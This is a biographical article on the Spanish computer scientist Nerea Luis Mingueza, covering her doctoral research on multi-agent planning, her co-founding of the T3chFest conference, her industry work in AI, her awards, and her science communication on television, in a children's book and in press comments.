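# Nerea Luis: computer scientist, AI engineer and science communicator

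## Computer science at Universidad Carlos III and the founding of T3chFest

Nerea Luis Mingueza is a Spanish computer scientist with a doctorate from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid (UC3M), a public university with a campus in Leganés, just south of the capital. Two speaker biographies, EuroPython's *Nerea Luis* (2025) and 4YFN's *Nerea Luis Mingueza*, describe her as an artificial intelligence (AI) consultant and co-founder of the company Lumi Labs. She also explains AI to the general public, for example in *La IA personaliza el aprendizaje, pero no reemplaza el trato humano*, a September 2026 interview with the Spanish education newspaper Magisnet.

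### School and degrees

In *The Generation that Finished Learning Analogically but Started Doing Business Digitally*, an essay she wrote at 29, Luis (2020) recalled that the internet helped her make her first website at secondary school, with a community around it. Nobody in her immediate family had ever set up a business, and she thought she would have been even less likely to choose a career in technology without the internet.

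The essay describes her education as public. In her doctoral thesis, *Plan Merging via Plan Reuse*, Luis Mingueza (2019) thanks I.E.S. El Espinillo, a state secondary school, for letting her come back and talk about what she had become, so she probably studied there. She credits its teachers and public education for what she became.

The titles and dates of her degrees before the doctorate are unconfirmed. The opening pages of her thesis list her papers, scholarships and prizes, but no bachelor's or master's degree. Biographies from EuroPython and 4YFN and a notice from Universidad Rey Juan Carlos, another Madrid university, mention no degree except the doctorate.

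Luis must have held a UC3M degree by 2015 at the latest. Her thesis lists a 2019 UC3M award in the alumni category, which the university gave to former students who had graduated between 2013 and 2015 or more than five years before the ceremony (UC3M, 2019). That degree cannot be her doctorate, since the thesis is dated 20 May 2019, nine days before the university announced the prizes. She probably also took a master's degree, because Spanish doctoral programmes normally require study at that level, but this is an inference from the rules.

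### Robots, a doctorate and four months in Pittsburgh

In 2012 Luis went to the Planning and Learning Group (PLG), a research group in UC3M's computer science department, and asked to work with robots. "Planning" here means automated planning, the branch of AI that computes a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. For example, given a delivery company's trucks, parcels and addresses, a planning program finds an order of loading and driving that gets every parcel delivered. Choosing a robot's next action is the same kind of problem, which is why a student interested in robots might approach a planning group. The group still works with robots. Sergio Caño, a master's student there, lists robotics, 3D sensors and human-robot interaction among the areas in which he develops software.

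Luis decided to do a doctorate in AI at the end of 2014. Daniel Borrajo was the first to support the decision and became her supervisor, and Susana Fernández joined him soon afterwards. Luis already had research experience by then, and in 2014 she and Borrajo published a workshop paper on an early version of a planner that became part of her thesis. The thesis is about planning for several agents, such as robots or trucks, that must solve a task together.

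While working on her thesis, she also taught at the university, and in her acknowledgements she thanks a colleague for "innumerable" shared hours of teaching. In 2015 she and two co-authors published a paper on opinion mining, the automatic extraction of opinions from text, that used a method modelled on the immune system. In 2016 she presented a paper on how robots can collaborate in a warehouse at a workshop of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in New York.

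That same year she spent four months at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh under Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist known for her work on planning and robot teams. UC3M paid part of the cost through its grants for doctoral stays abroad. In the acknowledgements, Luis switches from Spanish to English to thank Veloso, whom she describes as a role model who encouraged her to believe in her own ideas. She calls the stay a chance to start from scratch.

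Luis's stay in Pittsburgh also led to later work. Tiago Pereira, whom she appears to thank for hours in the laboratory during and after the stay, was a co-author of two later papers on planning for robots. According to the thesis, Luis coordinated the international collaboration behind the second. In Pittsburgh she also met Luz Rello, who was then trying to start a project called Change Dyslexia.

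Luis's doctorate took four and a half years. She opens the thesis acknowledgements with an invented conversation among planning algorithms. One congratulates her on a valid plan. RRPT-PLAN, a program she wrote for the thesis to repair faulty plans instead of starting again from nothing, objects that nobody executes a plan that long at the first attempt and that she had to replan several times. PMR, her multi-agent planner, adds that the task was too big for one agent and had to be divided.

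### T3chFest

Before she chose the doctorate, Luis had already helped start T3chFest (pronounced "tekfest"), an annual technology conference on UC3M's Leganés campus. Palacios Alonso (2022) says in *Master Class by Nerea Luis Mingueza*, a notice from Universidad Rey Juan Carlos, that Luis co-founded it in 2013. The list of past editions on T3chFest's *Next edition* page begins in that year.

The other founders' names are less certain. Nerdearla (2026), a Latin American technology festival whose organisers spoke at T3chFest, says only that UC3M students created T3chFest. In her thesis Luis thanks a team of four, Baldo, Mario, Áxel and David, whom she calls a second family, but she does not say which of them were involved from the start. Mario is presumably Mario Montes, whom Nerdearla names as T3chFest's organiser for more than ten years. Baldo may well be A. Baldominos, Luis's co-author on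 the opinion-mining paper.

T3chFest is a non-profit event that students and alumni run in their free time. According to its *Know us!* page, they manage the event, select the talks and run a hackathon and contests. Other collaborators help with particular parts of the organisation, and volunteers help during the two days of the event. The organisers told UC3M (2024) that they want T3chFest to be where "university and business come together", and the 2024 programme included both. It opened with a talk on the programming behind giant video installations such as the façade of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. UC3M researchers and alumni spoke about quantum games, augmented reality for planning medical treatment, and cybersecurity in Minecraft. There was also space for more than 20 companies, which came partly to recruit. One of the sponsors was Sngular, the technology company that Luis had joined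 after her doctorate. Earlier that week, the organisers held a day of talks and workshops for secondary-school pupils.

Anyone can propose a talk at T3chFest. In the *Call for Talks* for the 2024 edition, the organisers asked for proposals on technological innovation at any level of difficulty, with some preference for inspirational ones. Applicants did not need to have spoken in public before, and the organisers intended to cover travel, food and lodging. In the *Call for Talks* for 2023, they directed anyone planning a promotional activity to the sponsorship page instead.

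The call closes in December and the organisers then evaluate the proposals. In her thesis, Luis looks forward to many more years of voting on talks at Christmas and, at Reyes (the Spanish feast of 6 January), handing out presents that make the technology sector "more diverse and accessible". The presents are presumably the acceptances.

T3chFest used to be free to attend, and in 2019 visitors only had to register for a ticket. By 2024 it sold a separate ticket for each day at a symbolic price. According to T3chFest's *Agenda* for that year, the charge was meant to discourage people from booking and not turning up, and all the money went to charitable causes. UC3M's announcement of the same edition says that students got in free, so perhaps only professionals paid. People could also watch on YouTube. All talks had live subtitles, and those in the first track were interpreted into Spanish Sign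 Language.

According to the available figures, T3chFest was already large before the pandemic and came back somewhat smaller. It had 2,000 attendees and 15,500 live stream views in 2019, and received 921 proposals for 2020. The 2020 edition seems not to have taken place. The page with those figures calls 2019 the last edition held, and the conference's list goes from 2020 to an online event, T3chDays, and then to 2023. Covid-19 is the likely reason, since T3chFest is normally held in March and Madrid closed its universities in March 2020. When Luis wrote in November 2020 that the event welcomed over 2,000 attendees and 90 speakers every year, she was describing its size before the interruption.

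T3chFest reported more than 1,600 people on site, over 12,000 streaming views, 687 proposals, and more than 70 talks and 30 sponsors for its 2023 edition. The organisers chose 60 people from 749 applicants in 2024, or about one in twelve, according to a UC3M research group's *Alicia Pose Díez de la Lastra at T3chFest 2024*.

There is little evidence about the two most recent editions. Motherbase, a business directory that reproduces the conference's description of itself, lists the 2025 edition as taking place on 13 and 14 March with more than 2,000 attendees. That figure is promotional and may not be a count of who came that year. The same entry calls the 2025 event "T3chFest 10", which is correct only if 2020 is not counted, since there were seven editions from 2013 to 2019 and one each in 2023, 2024 and 2025. For 2026, Nerdearla describes two days with four simultaneous tracks and a welcome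 from a UC3M vice-rector, but gives no attendance figure.

It is unclear whether Luis had a role in T3chFest in 2025 or 2026. She was clearly one of the organisers in 2019, when she wrote about the years of voting still to come. Nerdearla's account of 2026 does not mention her, and her biographies for EuroPython and 4YFN omit T3chFest.

### Women's communities and StarCraft

Luis writes in the acknowledgements of her thesis that T3chFest led her to other events and communities. She names R-Ladies and PyLadies, international networks for women who program in R and Python, and the Google Developer Groups, which are open to everyone. She also greets "my dear Ferminas", whom she does not identify, and tells them that this is only the beginning. She says that if she and her friends had fought for anything, it was to hear more women's voices and to amplify them. She does not make clear which of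 these groups she helped to run and which she only took part in.

T3chFest's values also included support for the presence of women in technology, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe's note *Events/2019/T3chfest in Madrid, Spain* (2019). In her 2020 essay, Luis credited mentoring, most of it from women in technology and universities, for the exceptional things that had happened to her over the previous eight years. She had joined the PLG at the start of that period, in 2012.

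She also presented research at events for women in computing, including two posters in 2018 from a side project on the video game StarCraft. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army in real time, while seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. A program that plays the game has to combine long-term plans with split-second decisions, using incomplete information. This had made StarCraft a popular test for AI, with annual competitions between programs since 2010. Delft University of Technology had also opened a course on multi-agent systems in StarCraft to more than 200 students. The publisher had made the game free in 2017.

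Luis and Moisés Martínez, her co-author on the warehouse paper, worked together on STAICRAFT, a teaching project they described as an educational platform for artificial intelligence. They presented it as a poster in Belgrade in October 2018 at womENcourage, a yearly European gathering for women in computing. The 2018 event drew participants from 23 countries, according to ACM Women Europe's *womENcourage 2018*.

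The pair also used the game for research. A paper at the Spanish AI association's conference, with Martínez as first author, covered planning at several levels in StarCraft: Brood War, an expansion of the original game. A second poster, at the Women in Machine Learning workshop in Montréal, applied reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a reward. The thesis lists all three as unrelated to its subject. It records only the first poster for STAICRAFT, so it is uncertain whether any class used the platform.

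## From Sngular to independent consultancy, and the awards she received

Luis moved from university research to industry within months of finishing her thesis in May 2019. She was still a UC3M researcher when she received a state honour on 19 June, according to the Spanish royal household's notes on the recipients (Casa Real, *Informe individual de condecorados*, 2019). On 24 November 2020, Luis wrote that she had been in industry for just over a year. If Sngular was her first employer in industry, she joined it in the second half of 2019, most likely in the autumn.

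### Engineer and director at Sngular

Her first known title at Sngular was data engineer, given in the biographical note to her November 2020 essay, which was published by the communications consultancy LLYC. Data engineers build the systems that collect, clean and store data for analysis or model training. The title may not have been exact, because LLYC's *The 120 Spanish- and Portuguese-Speaking Future Leaders*, a list that the same note dates to 2020, describes her as an AI engineer.

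In May 2022, Palacios Alonso described her as an AI engineer leading projects in machine learning, computer vision and responsible AI. He was announcing that she would give the master class at two graduation ceremonies at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos, for the classes of 2019–20 and 2020–21. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in examples instead of following handwritten rules. Computer vision is the analysis of images and video. Responsible AI is a looser term for work on making AI systems fair, transparent and accountable.

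A year later she was Sngular's Artificial Intelligence Director, according to *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Luis Mingueza, 2023), an article published on the company's website on 15 June. She probably took the post between May 2022 and June 2023, although Palacios Alonso may have been working from an old biography. Her later biographies for EuroPython and 4YFN confirm that she directed the AI team and add that she also led projects in natural language processing, the analysis and generation of text.

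None of her projects seems to have a public description. The biographies list fields of work but no clients, methods or results, and her 2023 article is about employment, misinformation and regulation. She comes closest to describing commercial work when she lists tasks that suited AI at the time: detecting anomalies, transcribing audio and extracting specific values from a simple document. Companies often pay for such systems, but she does not say that her team built any. Public sources therefore do not show how well her projects worked, or how much of the technical work she did herself once she was managing others.

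The work was quite different from her doctoral research on planning for several agents. A planning program starts with an exact description of the available actions and what each one changes. It needs no training examples, and anyone can check the answer by following the plan step by step. A program that recognises objects in photographs usually has no such description, so it learns from labelled pictures, and its developers estimate its error rate by testing it on pictures not used in training. If the training pictures include few people from some group, the program may make more mistakes with that group, and its developers may not notice unless they test for it.

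In the 2023 article, Luis wrote that mistakes and biases had pushed people in the field to ask more than technical questions, and that diversity in both teams and data sets was essential for detecting and reducing bias. She expected audits that would trace, to some extent, the data behind a model. She saw early signs of this in model cards, which are short documents on how a model was made and what it is for, and in licences written specifically for AI models.

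She had some experience with machine learning when she joined Sngular. She had published the 2015 paper on extracting opinions from text and presented the 2018 poster on reinforcement learning in StarCraft, but both were side projects.

### Her view of leadership

Luis says little in her 2020 essay about why she left research. She had spent several years in academia as a trainee researcher and teacher, and found that leaders were much more common in industry. Moving to a company also meant working in a team again, outside university teaching.

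Luis sees a leader as someone who brings out each team member's full potential and combines their skills so that they complement one another. The members should also develop professionally, in a diverse environment and "without egos". She writes that few things at work are as beautiful as seeing someone grow, especially if you mentored them.

She wrote that not all leaders wear suits, and that not all are entrepreneurs in their twenties who left school early for Silicon Valley. She wanted more recognition for people who encourage a team to learn together. She did not reject entrepreneurship, though, and thought a future leader should be able to create something for a diverse and global audience, and should use data to measure results and make less biased decisions. She also expected teams to be spread across cities or countries, since many people of her generation could work with little more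 than a laptop and a smartphone.

Luis links this to her own experience as a woman in technology. Role models she identified with helped her see herself as a leader, but she says the process "cost me 10 years of my life". She hoped that recognising new kinds of leaders would lead more women to start businesses.

LLYC had chosen her as a future leader that year, which probably shaped the essay. She had been an engineer in industry for about a year when she wrote it, and apparently did not yet run the AI team. The essay is good evidence of what she valued in a leader, but not of how she later managed people.

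### Independent consulting and Lumi Labs

Luis left Sngular between June 2023, when she signed the article as the company's AI director, and 2025, when EuroPython described that job as her previous role. She may have left by late 2024. Science Media Centre Spain, which provides journalists with expert comment on science news, lists her as a freelance AI consultant on a page that also carries an item on the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The job description is undated, so the centre could have updated it later.

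EuroPython's 2025 biography describes her as an independent AI consultant and adviser. According to her biography for 4YFN, a start-up event in Barcelona, she also teaches at unnamed technical and business schools. Both biographies list ten years of experience in AI, which must include her doctorate, because she had worked in industry for only about six years by 2025.

Luis co-founded Lumi Labs, but neither biography includes who founded it with her, when it started or what it does. She may consult through it, or it may be a separate venture.

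These biographies are also the best evidence of her work in 2026. In September 2026, Magisnet introduced her as a doctor of computer science and AI specialist, without mentioning an employer or a company. This fits with independent work but does not confirm that she is still involved in Lumi Labs.

### Scholarships and prizes

Luis received most of her known awards before she joined Sngular. The first was a Women Techmakers scholarship from Google in 2016, while she was a doctoral student. Google says the programme encourages women to excel in computing and become leaders and role models in the field. Google had awarded the scholarship since 2004 and previously called it the Google Anita Borg Memorial Scholarship, after an American computer scientist who campaigned for women in computing.

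Only 20 women from Europe, the Middle East and Africa receive the scholarship each year, according to Nesvarova's *UT researcher selected for Google Women Techmakers program*, a report on a Dutch university's 2018 winner. The number may have been different in 2016. The evidence that Luis won it is the note to her 2020 essay and Palacios Alonso's notice. Their wording is so similar that they probably draw on the same biography, which she or her employer may have supplied.

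She may also have received scholarships from the Anita Borg Institute, a separate organisation, and from Google again in 2017, but this is unconfirmed. The two organisations' awards are easy to confuse because of the former name of Google's scholarship.

In 2018 the Cotec Foundation, a Spanish organisation that promotes innovation, invited Luis to contribute her expertise to its network of experts, "Los 100 de Cotec". Palacios Alonso gives her area as technology, talent and gender. The invitation was not a prize for a particular piece of work.

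She also won the Innovadoras TIC ("women innovators in information and communication technology") award from Fundación Cibervoluntarios, a Spanish foundation that organises volunteers to teach digital skills. Palacios Alonso does not date the award but mentions it between her 2018 and 2019 honours, so she most likely won it in 2018.

In her thesis, Luis lists a 2019 alumni prize from UC3M, one of the Awards for Excellence of the university's Social Council. UC3M says these awards recognise effort, quality, innovation and contribution to excellence among members of the university community. Banco Santander and Airbus supported the awards.

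### The Order of Civil Merit

The Order of Civil Merit is Luis's only known state honour and the best documented of her awards. King Felipe VI and Queen Letizia presented it at the Royal Palace in Madrid on 19 June 2019, the fifth anniversary of the king's proclamation. The order is for people who have given important service to the state through extraordinary work, according to La Moncloa's government note *Pedro Sánchez attends presentation of honours to 41 citizens* (2019). Public authorities and many social, cultural and economic organisations helped select the recipients.

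The 41 recipients were 22 men and 19 women from every Spanish region and the autonomous cities of Ceuta and Melilla. They included a beekeeper, a cheesemaker, a man who had given blood 161 times and a housewife aged 107, and most were not scientists or public figures. Luis, then 28, and Aurelia Bustos, an oncologist from Alicante, both worked with AI. Bustos had studied computer engineering and founded an organisation that applied AI to cancer research.

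Casa Real listed Luis as an AI researcher and entrepreneur. It honoured her more for public engagement than for research results, and did not mention her work on planning. It cited her for combining her doctorate with explaining technology and organising events, for co-founding T3chFest, and for being very active in initiatives to make women in science and technology more visible. It also praised her for remembering the importance of people in her view of AI.

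The entry describes her as a computer engineer, which suggests that she studied computer engineering for her first degree, and says that she lived in Villaverde, a district in the south of Madrid, early in her life. It also confirms that she attended I.E.S. El Espinillo, where she became curious about technology and the internet while drawing manga characters. It dates the founding of T3chFest to the end of 2012 rather than 2013, perhaps because the organisers began work some months before the first edition.

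The order has several grades, but Casa Real does not say which one Luis received. EuroPython presumably means this honour when it writes that the "Spanish Royal Family" has recognised her, though it is not a private award from the family, since Spain's foreign minister is the order's chancellor.

### Lists of leaders

Luis has also appeared on at least three lists of notable people. The first is the Top 100 women leaders in Spain, where she was in the category for newcomers. The note to her 2020 essay and Palacios Alonso both date this to 2019, but other accounts give 2018, possibly because a 2018 edition had its ceremony in 2019. A biography published soon after the listing supports 2019, but the year remains uncertain without the organiser's own list.

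In 2020 LLYC and its project partner Trivu named Luis among 120 young "Future Leaders" from Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking communities. LLYC was looking for people with a purpose, influence and the ability to rally others. The list has ten names from each of 12 countries, including the United States. The ten from Spain include Luis, the writer Elvira Sastre and the climate activist María Laín. Salvador Sobral, the Portuguese singer who won Eurovision in 2017, and the Mexican actress Yalitza Aparicio are also on the list. LLYC groups the names by country and does not rank them, although Luis's biographies call the list a ranking.

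According to her later biographies, Forbes named Luis one of 21 "changemakers" in Spain, a recognition Palacios Alonso dates to 2020. Forbes chose people for their capacity to transform reality and lead civil society, according to *Forbes List. The 23 'changemakers'* (2023), a note by the research institute ELLIS Alicante about a later list. That list had 23 names and came out around the start of 2023. If Forbes matches the number of names to the year, Luis's list was for 2021 and may have appeared at the end of 2020. This would also explain why the biography published with her essay in November 2020 mentions LLYC's list but not Forbes's.

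## Explaining AI to the public

Luis began explaining AI to non-specialists while she was still a researcher, and it later became a large part of her work. In November 2020 the biographical note to her essay for LLYC called her "a passionate speaker about artificial intelligence and robotics". By 2025 EuroPython was introducing her as a well-known science communicator who regularly worked in television and radio. Speaker biographies are promotional, but by then she had also published a children's book on AI.

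### Science in the Spanish parliament

Ciencia en el Parlamento ("Science in Parliament") started on social media in early 2018 to bring scientific evidence into policymaking in the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of the Spanish parliament. Luis may have been among the people it selected that year, while she was working on her thesis, but this is unconfirmed.

The initiative held its first sessions in Congress that November. More than 200 scientists and almost 100 members of parliament discussed 12 subjects, according to escepticos.es, a Spanish sceptics' website. The subjects included antimicrobial resistance, climate change, migration, and AI and big data. If Luis took part, she most likely worked on AI and big data, the subject closest to her research.

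The sessions led to a scientific advisory office. Ana Pastor, then president of Congress, promised to create it, according to BCN Science Corner's *Vídeos de les primeres jornades Ciencia en el Parlamento* (2018). Congress approved the office early the next year, and it became Oficina C, which writes short reports on the scientific evidence about subjects of interest to parliament. An advisory council that includes Spain's main research bodies proposes subjects, and the governing board of Congress chooses among them.

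One of the office's first four reports was on AI and health, according to the Congreso de los Diputados. The others covered green hydrogen, cancer treatment and cybersecurity. In May 2024 Oficina C (2024) announced that it would also report on AI and education. Many scientists had campaigned for the office, so anything Luis did in 2018 would have been a small part of the effort.

### Television and radio

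Luis has presented technology on Órbita Laika, a science programme on La 2, the second channel of the public broadcaster RTVE. The programme began in 2014 and mixes humour, interviews and experiments, according to *Comunicación científica para jóvenes* (Prieto-Arosa, Castellanos-Pineda and Túñez-López, 2026). Its ninth season ended in December 2023, and after a break it returned for a tenth with Eduardo Sáenz de Cabezón as presenter.

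Specialists on the programme have their own sections. In the tenth season, the researcher Elisabet Prats ran the chemistry section, according to a notice from her institute, IMB-CNM (*Researcher Elisabet Prats heads the Chemistry section*, 2024). Episodes that season looked at the science behind subjects such as counterfeiting, amusement parks and the Titanic. Luis probably explained the technology related to each episode's subject, but there is no public description of her section.

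It is also unclear which seasons she worked on. In 2025 EuroPython called the technology section new and wrote that she had been collaborating "for these seasons", which suggests at least two. RTVE was still publishing articles about the programme in September 2026, including *¿Por qué cambiamos tanto en la adolescencia?* (Montufo Solervicens, 2026), on genes and hormones, but Luis may no longer have been a contributor.

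The programme seems to have had trouble reaching young people online. Prieto-Arosa and colleagues examined two episodes from late 2023, the programme's last ten Instagram posts of that year, and TikTok videos with its hashtag. They found little interaction and minimal reach, and described its presence there as that of a "ghost". They blamed material that still followed traditional television formats, and recommended short videos and more participation.

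However, the study measured engagement between 18 April and 16 May 2024, during the break between seasons, when activity was likely to be low. It is therefore better evidence of how RTVE adapted the programme for social media than of how many young people watched it. It did not assess Luis's section.

Luis has also contributed to *Cuerpos Especiales*, a humorous morning show on the music radio station Europa FM. This information, like that about her work on *Órbita Laika*, comes from her EuroPython biography, which does not give the dates or topics of her radio appearances.

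### Talks

Luis has spoken to general and technical audiences. At the Hay Festival, a festival of literature and ideas, she discussed AI, robotics and digital culture with Mónica Rikic, an electronic artist and programmer whose work explores the boundary between people and machines. Miquel Molina, assistant editor of the newspaper La Vanguardia, led the conversation in Spanish. The organisers planned to cover the advantages of these technologies and the ethical questions they raise. The event's date is uncertain.

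Her audience at EuroPython 2025, a conference for Python programmers, was more technical. Her talk, "The Boom of Generative AI: realities, promises and awkward situations", was about AI that produces new text, images or other material. The title suggests that she discussed failures as well as successes.

She may also have spoken in 2025 at the Digital Enterprise Show, a business technology fair in Málaga, but this is unconfirmed.

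### A robot, a recipe and a box of toys

*Mi primer libro sobre inteligencia artificial* ("My first book about artificial intelligence"; Luis Mingueza, 2025), a children's book illustrated by Ignacio Hernández, is the best example of how Luis explains technical ideas. Published in January 2025, it starts with programming and the internet, and also introduces robots and AI.

Luis compares programming to writing a recipe that tells a computer what to do. She then asks the reader to imagine a robot that has to put toys away in a box. The robot needs step-by-step instructions, which are the code. She gives the technical term only after the example.

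The comparison works because a recipe has an order, and changing the order can ruin the result. A robot that opens its hand before it reaches the box will drop the toy on the floor. The word "exactly" fits recipes less well, because they leave a lot to the cook. Someone who reads "add salt" knows roughly how much to add, but a programmer may have to specify how the robot finds a toy, how hard it grips and what it does when the box is full.

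A small puzzle beside the text, a block of numbers and letters beginning 72 65 63, spells "recoge el juguete" ("pick up the toy") in a standard code that computers use for letters. A child can see the instruction both in Spanish and in a form closer to the one a computer stores, though most children would need an adult to decode it. The book opens with "¡Hola, mundo!" ("Hello, world!"), the message that beginners traditionally display with their first program.

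Luis compares the internet to a large spider's web that connects computers and phones all over the world. When someone sends a message or looks something up, their device communicates with others to find and deliver the information. She then discusses video calls, films and homework, followed by internet-connected fridges, washing machines and lights. The comparison shows that devices are linked through one another, but not that a message travels in small pieces, which can take different routes.

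The recipe analogy fits ordinary programming better than AI, because in automated planning and machine learning the programmer does not write out every step. Luis introduces AI separately, as a field in which machines "learn from us" and help people make decisions.

She also tells children that programming is no longer only for scientists and engineers, and that anyone can learn it. She recommends tools such as Scratch, which children can use to make games and animations without complicated mathematics.

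### Her comment on the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

On 8 October 2024, the Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work that made machine learning with artificial neural networks possible. Science Media Centre Spain's *Nobel Prize in Physics for Hinton and Hopfield* (2024) collected reactions from 15 experts, including Luis.

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives, weighting some more heavily than others, and passes on the result. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The statistician Anabel Forte Deltell explained in her reaction that this is difficult with many layers because the connection between the final error and the original data gets lost. Backpropagation, a method that Hinton helped develop, carries the error backwards through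 the network so the algorithm can improve the weights in every layer.

In a two-sentence comment, Luis called the discovery of artificial neural networks a turning point that transformed the ability of machines "to convert data into knowledge". She added that the same foundations had made it possible to build larger systems in deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, and multimodal systems, which work with several kinds of data at once, such as text and images.

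She based her assessment on what neural networks later made possible. She did not name either winner, describe what each had contributed or say whether they deserved the prize. She also referred loosely to the "discovery" of neural networks, which Hopfield and Hinton did not invent. Víctor Etxebarria, an engineering professor at the University of the Basque Country, pointed out that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proposed them first.

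Other experts were more willing to judge the decision. Etxebarria thought it was a mistake, because the work had only a "lateral relationship" to physics and the committee seemed to be following fashion. Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI research in Spain, thought it was unfair to leave out Terry Sejnowski, who had worked with Hinton on an early type of neural network called the Boltzmann machine. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and society, thought the choice was wise because AI had affected many fields of science.

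Isabelle Hupont Torres, a scientific officer at the European Commission, pointed out the lack of women among the winners of such prizes. Luis did not mention this in her comment, although the visibility of women in technology had been one of her causes for years.

### Her views on AI and society

Luis ended her 2020 essay with the hope that her generation would continue to improve the relationship between people and machines without forgetting what makes people human. In her view, people can create, have ideas and investigate because they can infer and interpret, and AI can add to this by improving a product, a service or a whole field of knowledge. She wanted people to decide "which parts we leave to the machines" and which to do themselves, and then to work with the machines.

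She argued that people should choose what to hand over to AI, but did not explain how to decide. In her 2023 article for Sngular, she listed narrow tasks as suited to AI, such as transcribing audio, where a person can usually check the result against the original. A list like this goes out of date as AI improves, but her argument does not depend on what AI can do in a given year.

Her comments on bias also became more detailed. In 2020 she presented data as a remedy for biased decisions, while in 2023 she was concerned with bias in AI systems. The two views are compatible. A company that studies its records may find that it has promoted women less often than men with the same results, but a program trained on those records to recommend promotions may learn the same bias.

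In her most recent known statement, the Magisnet interview of 14 September 2026, Luis said that "AI personalises learning, but does not replace human contact." Magisnet also reported that she favours taking advantage of the technology with a critical attitude. Personalising learning can mean giving one pupil easier exercises and another a different explanation of the same idea. Her claim does not by itself imply that pupils who use AI will learn more.
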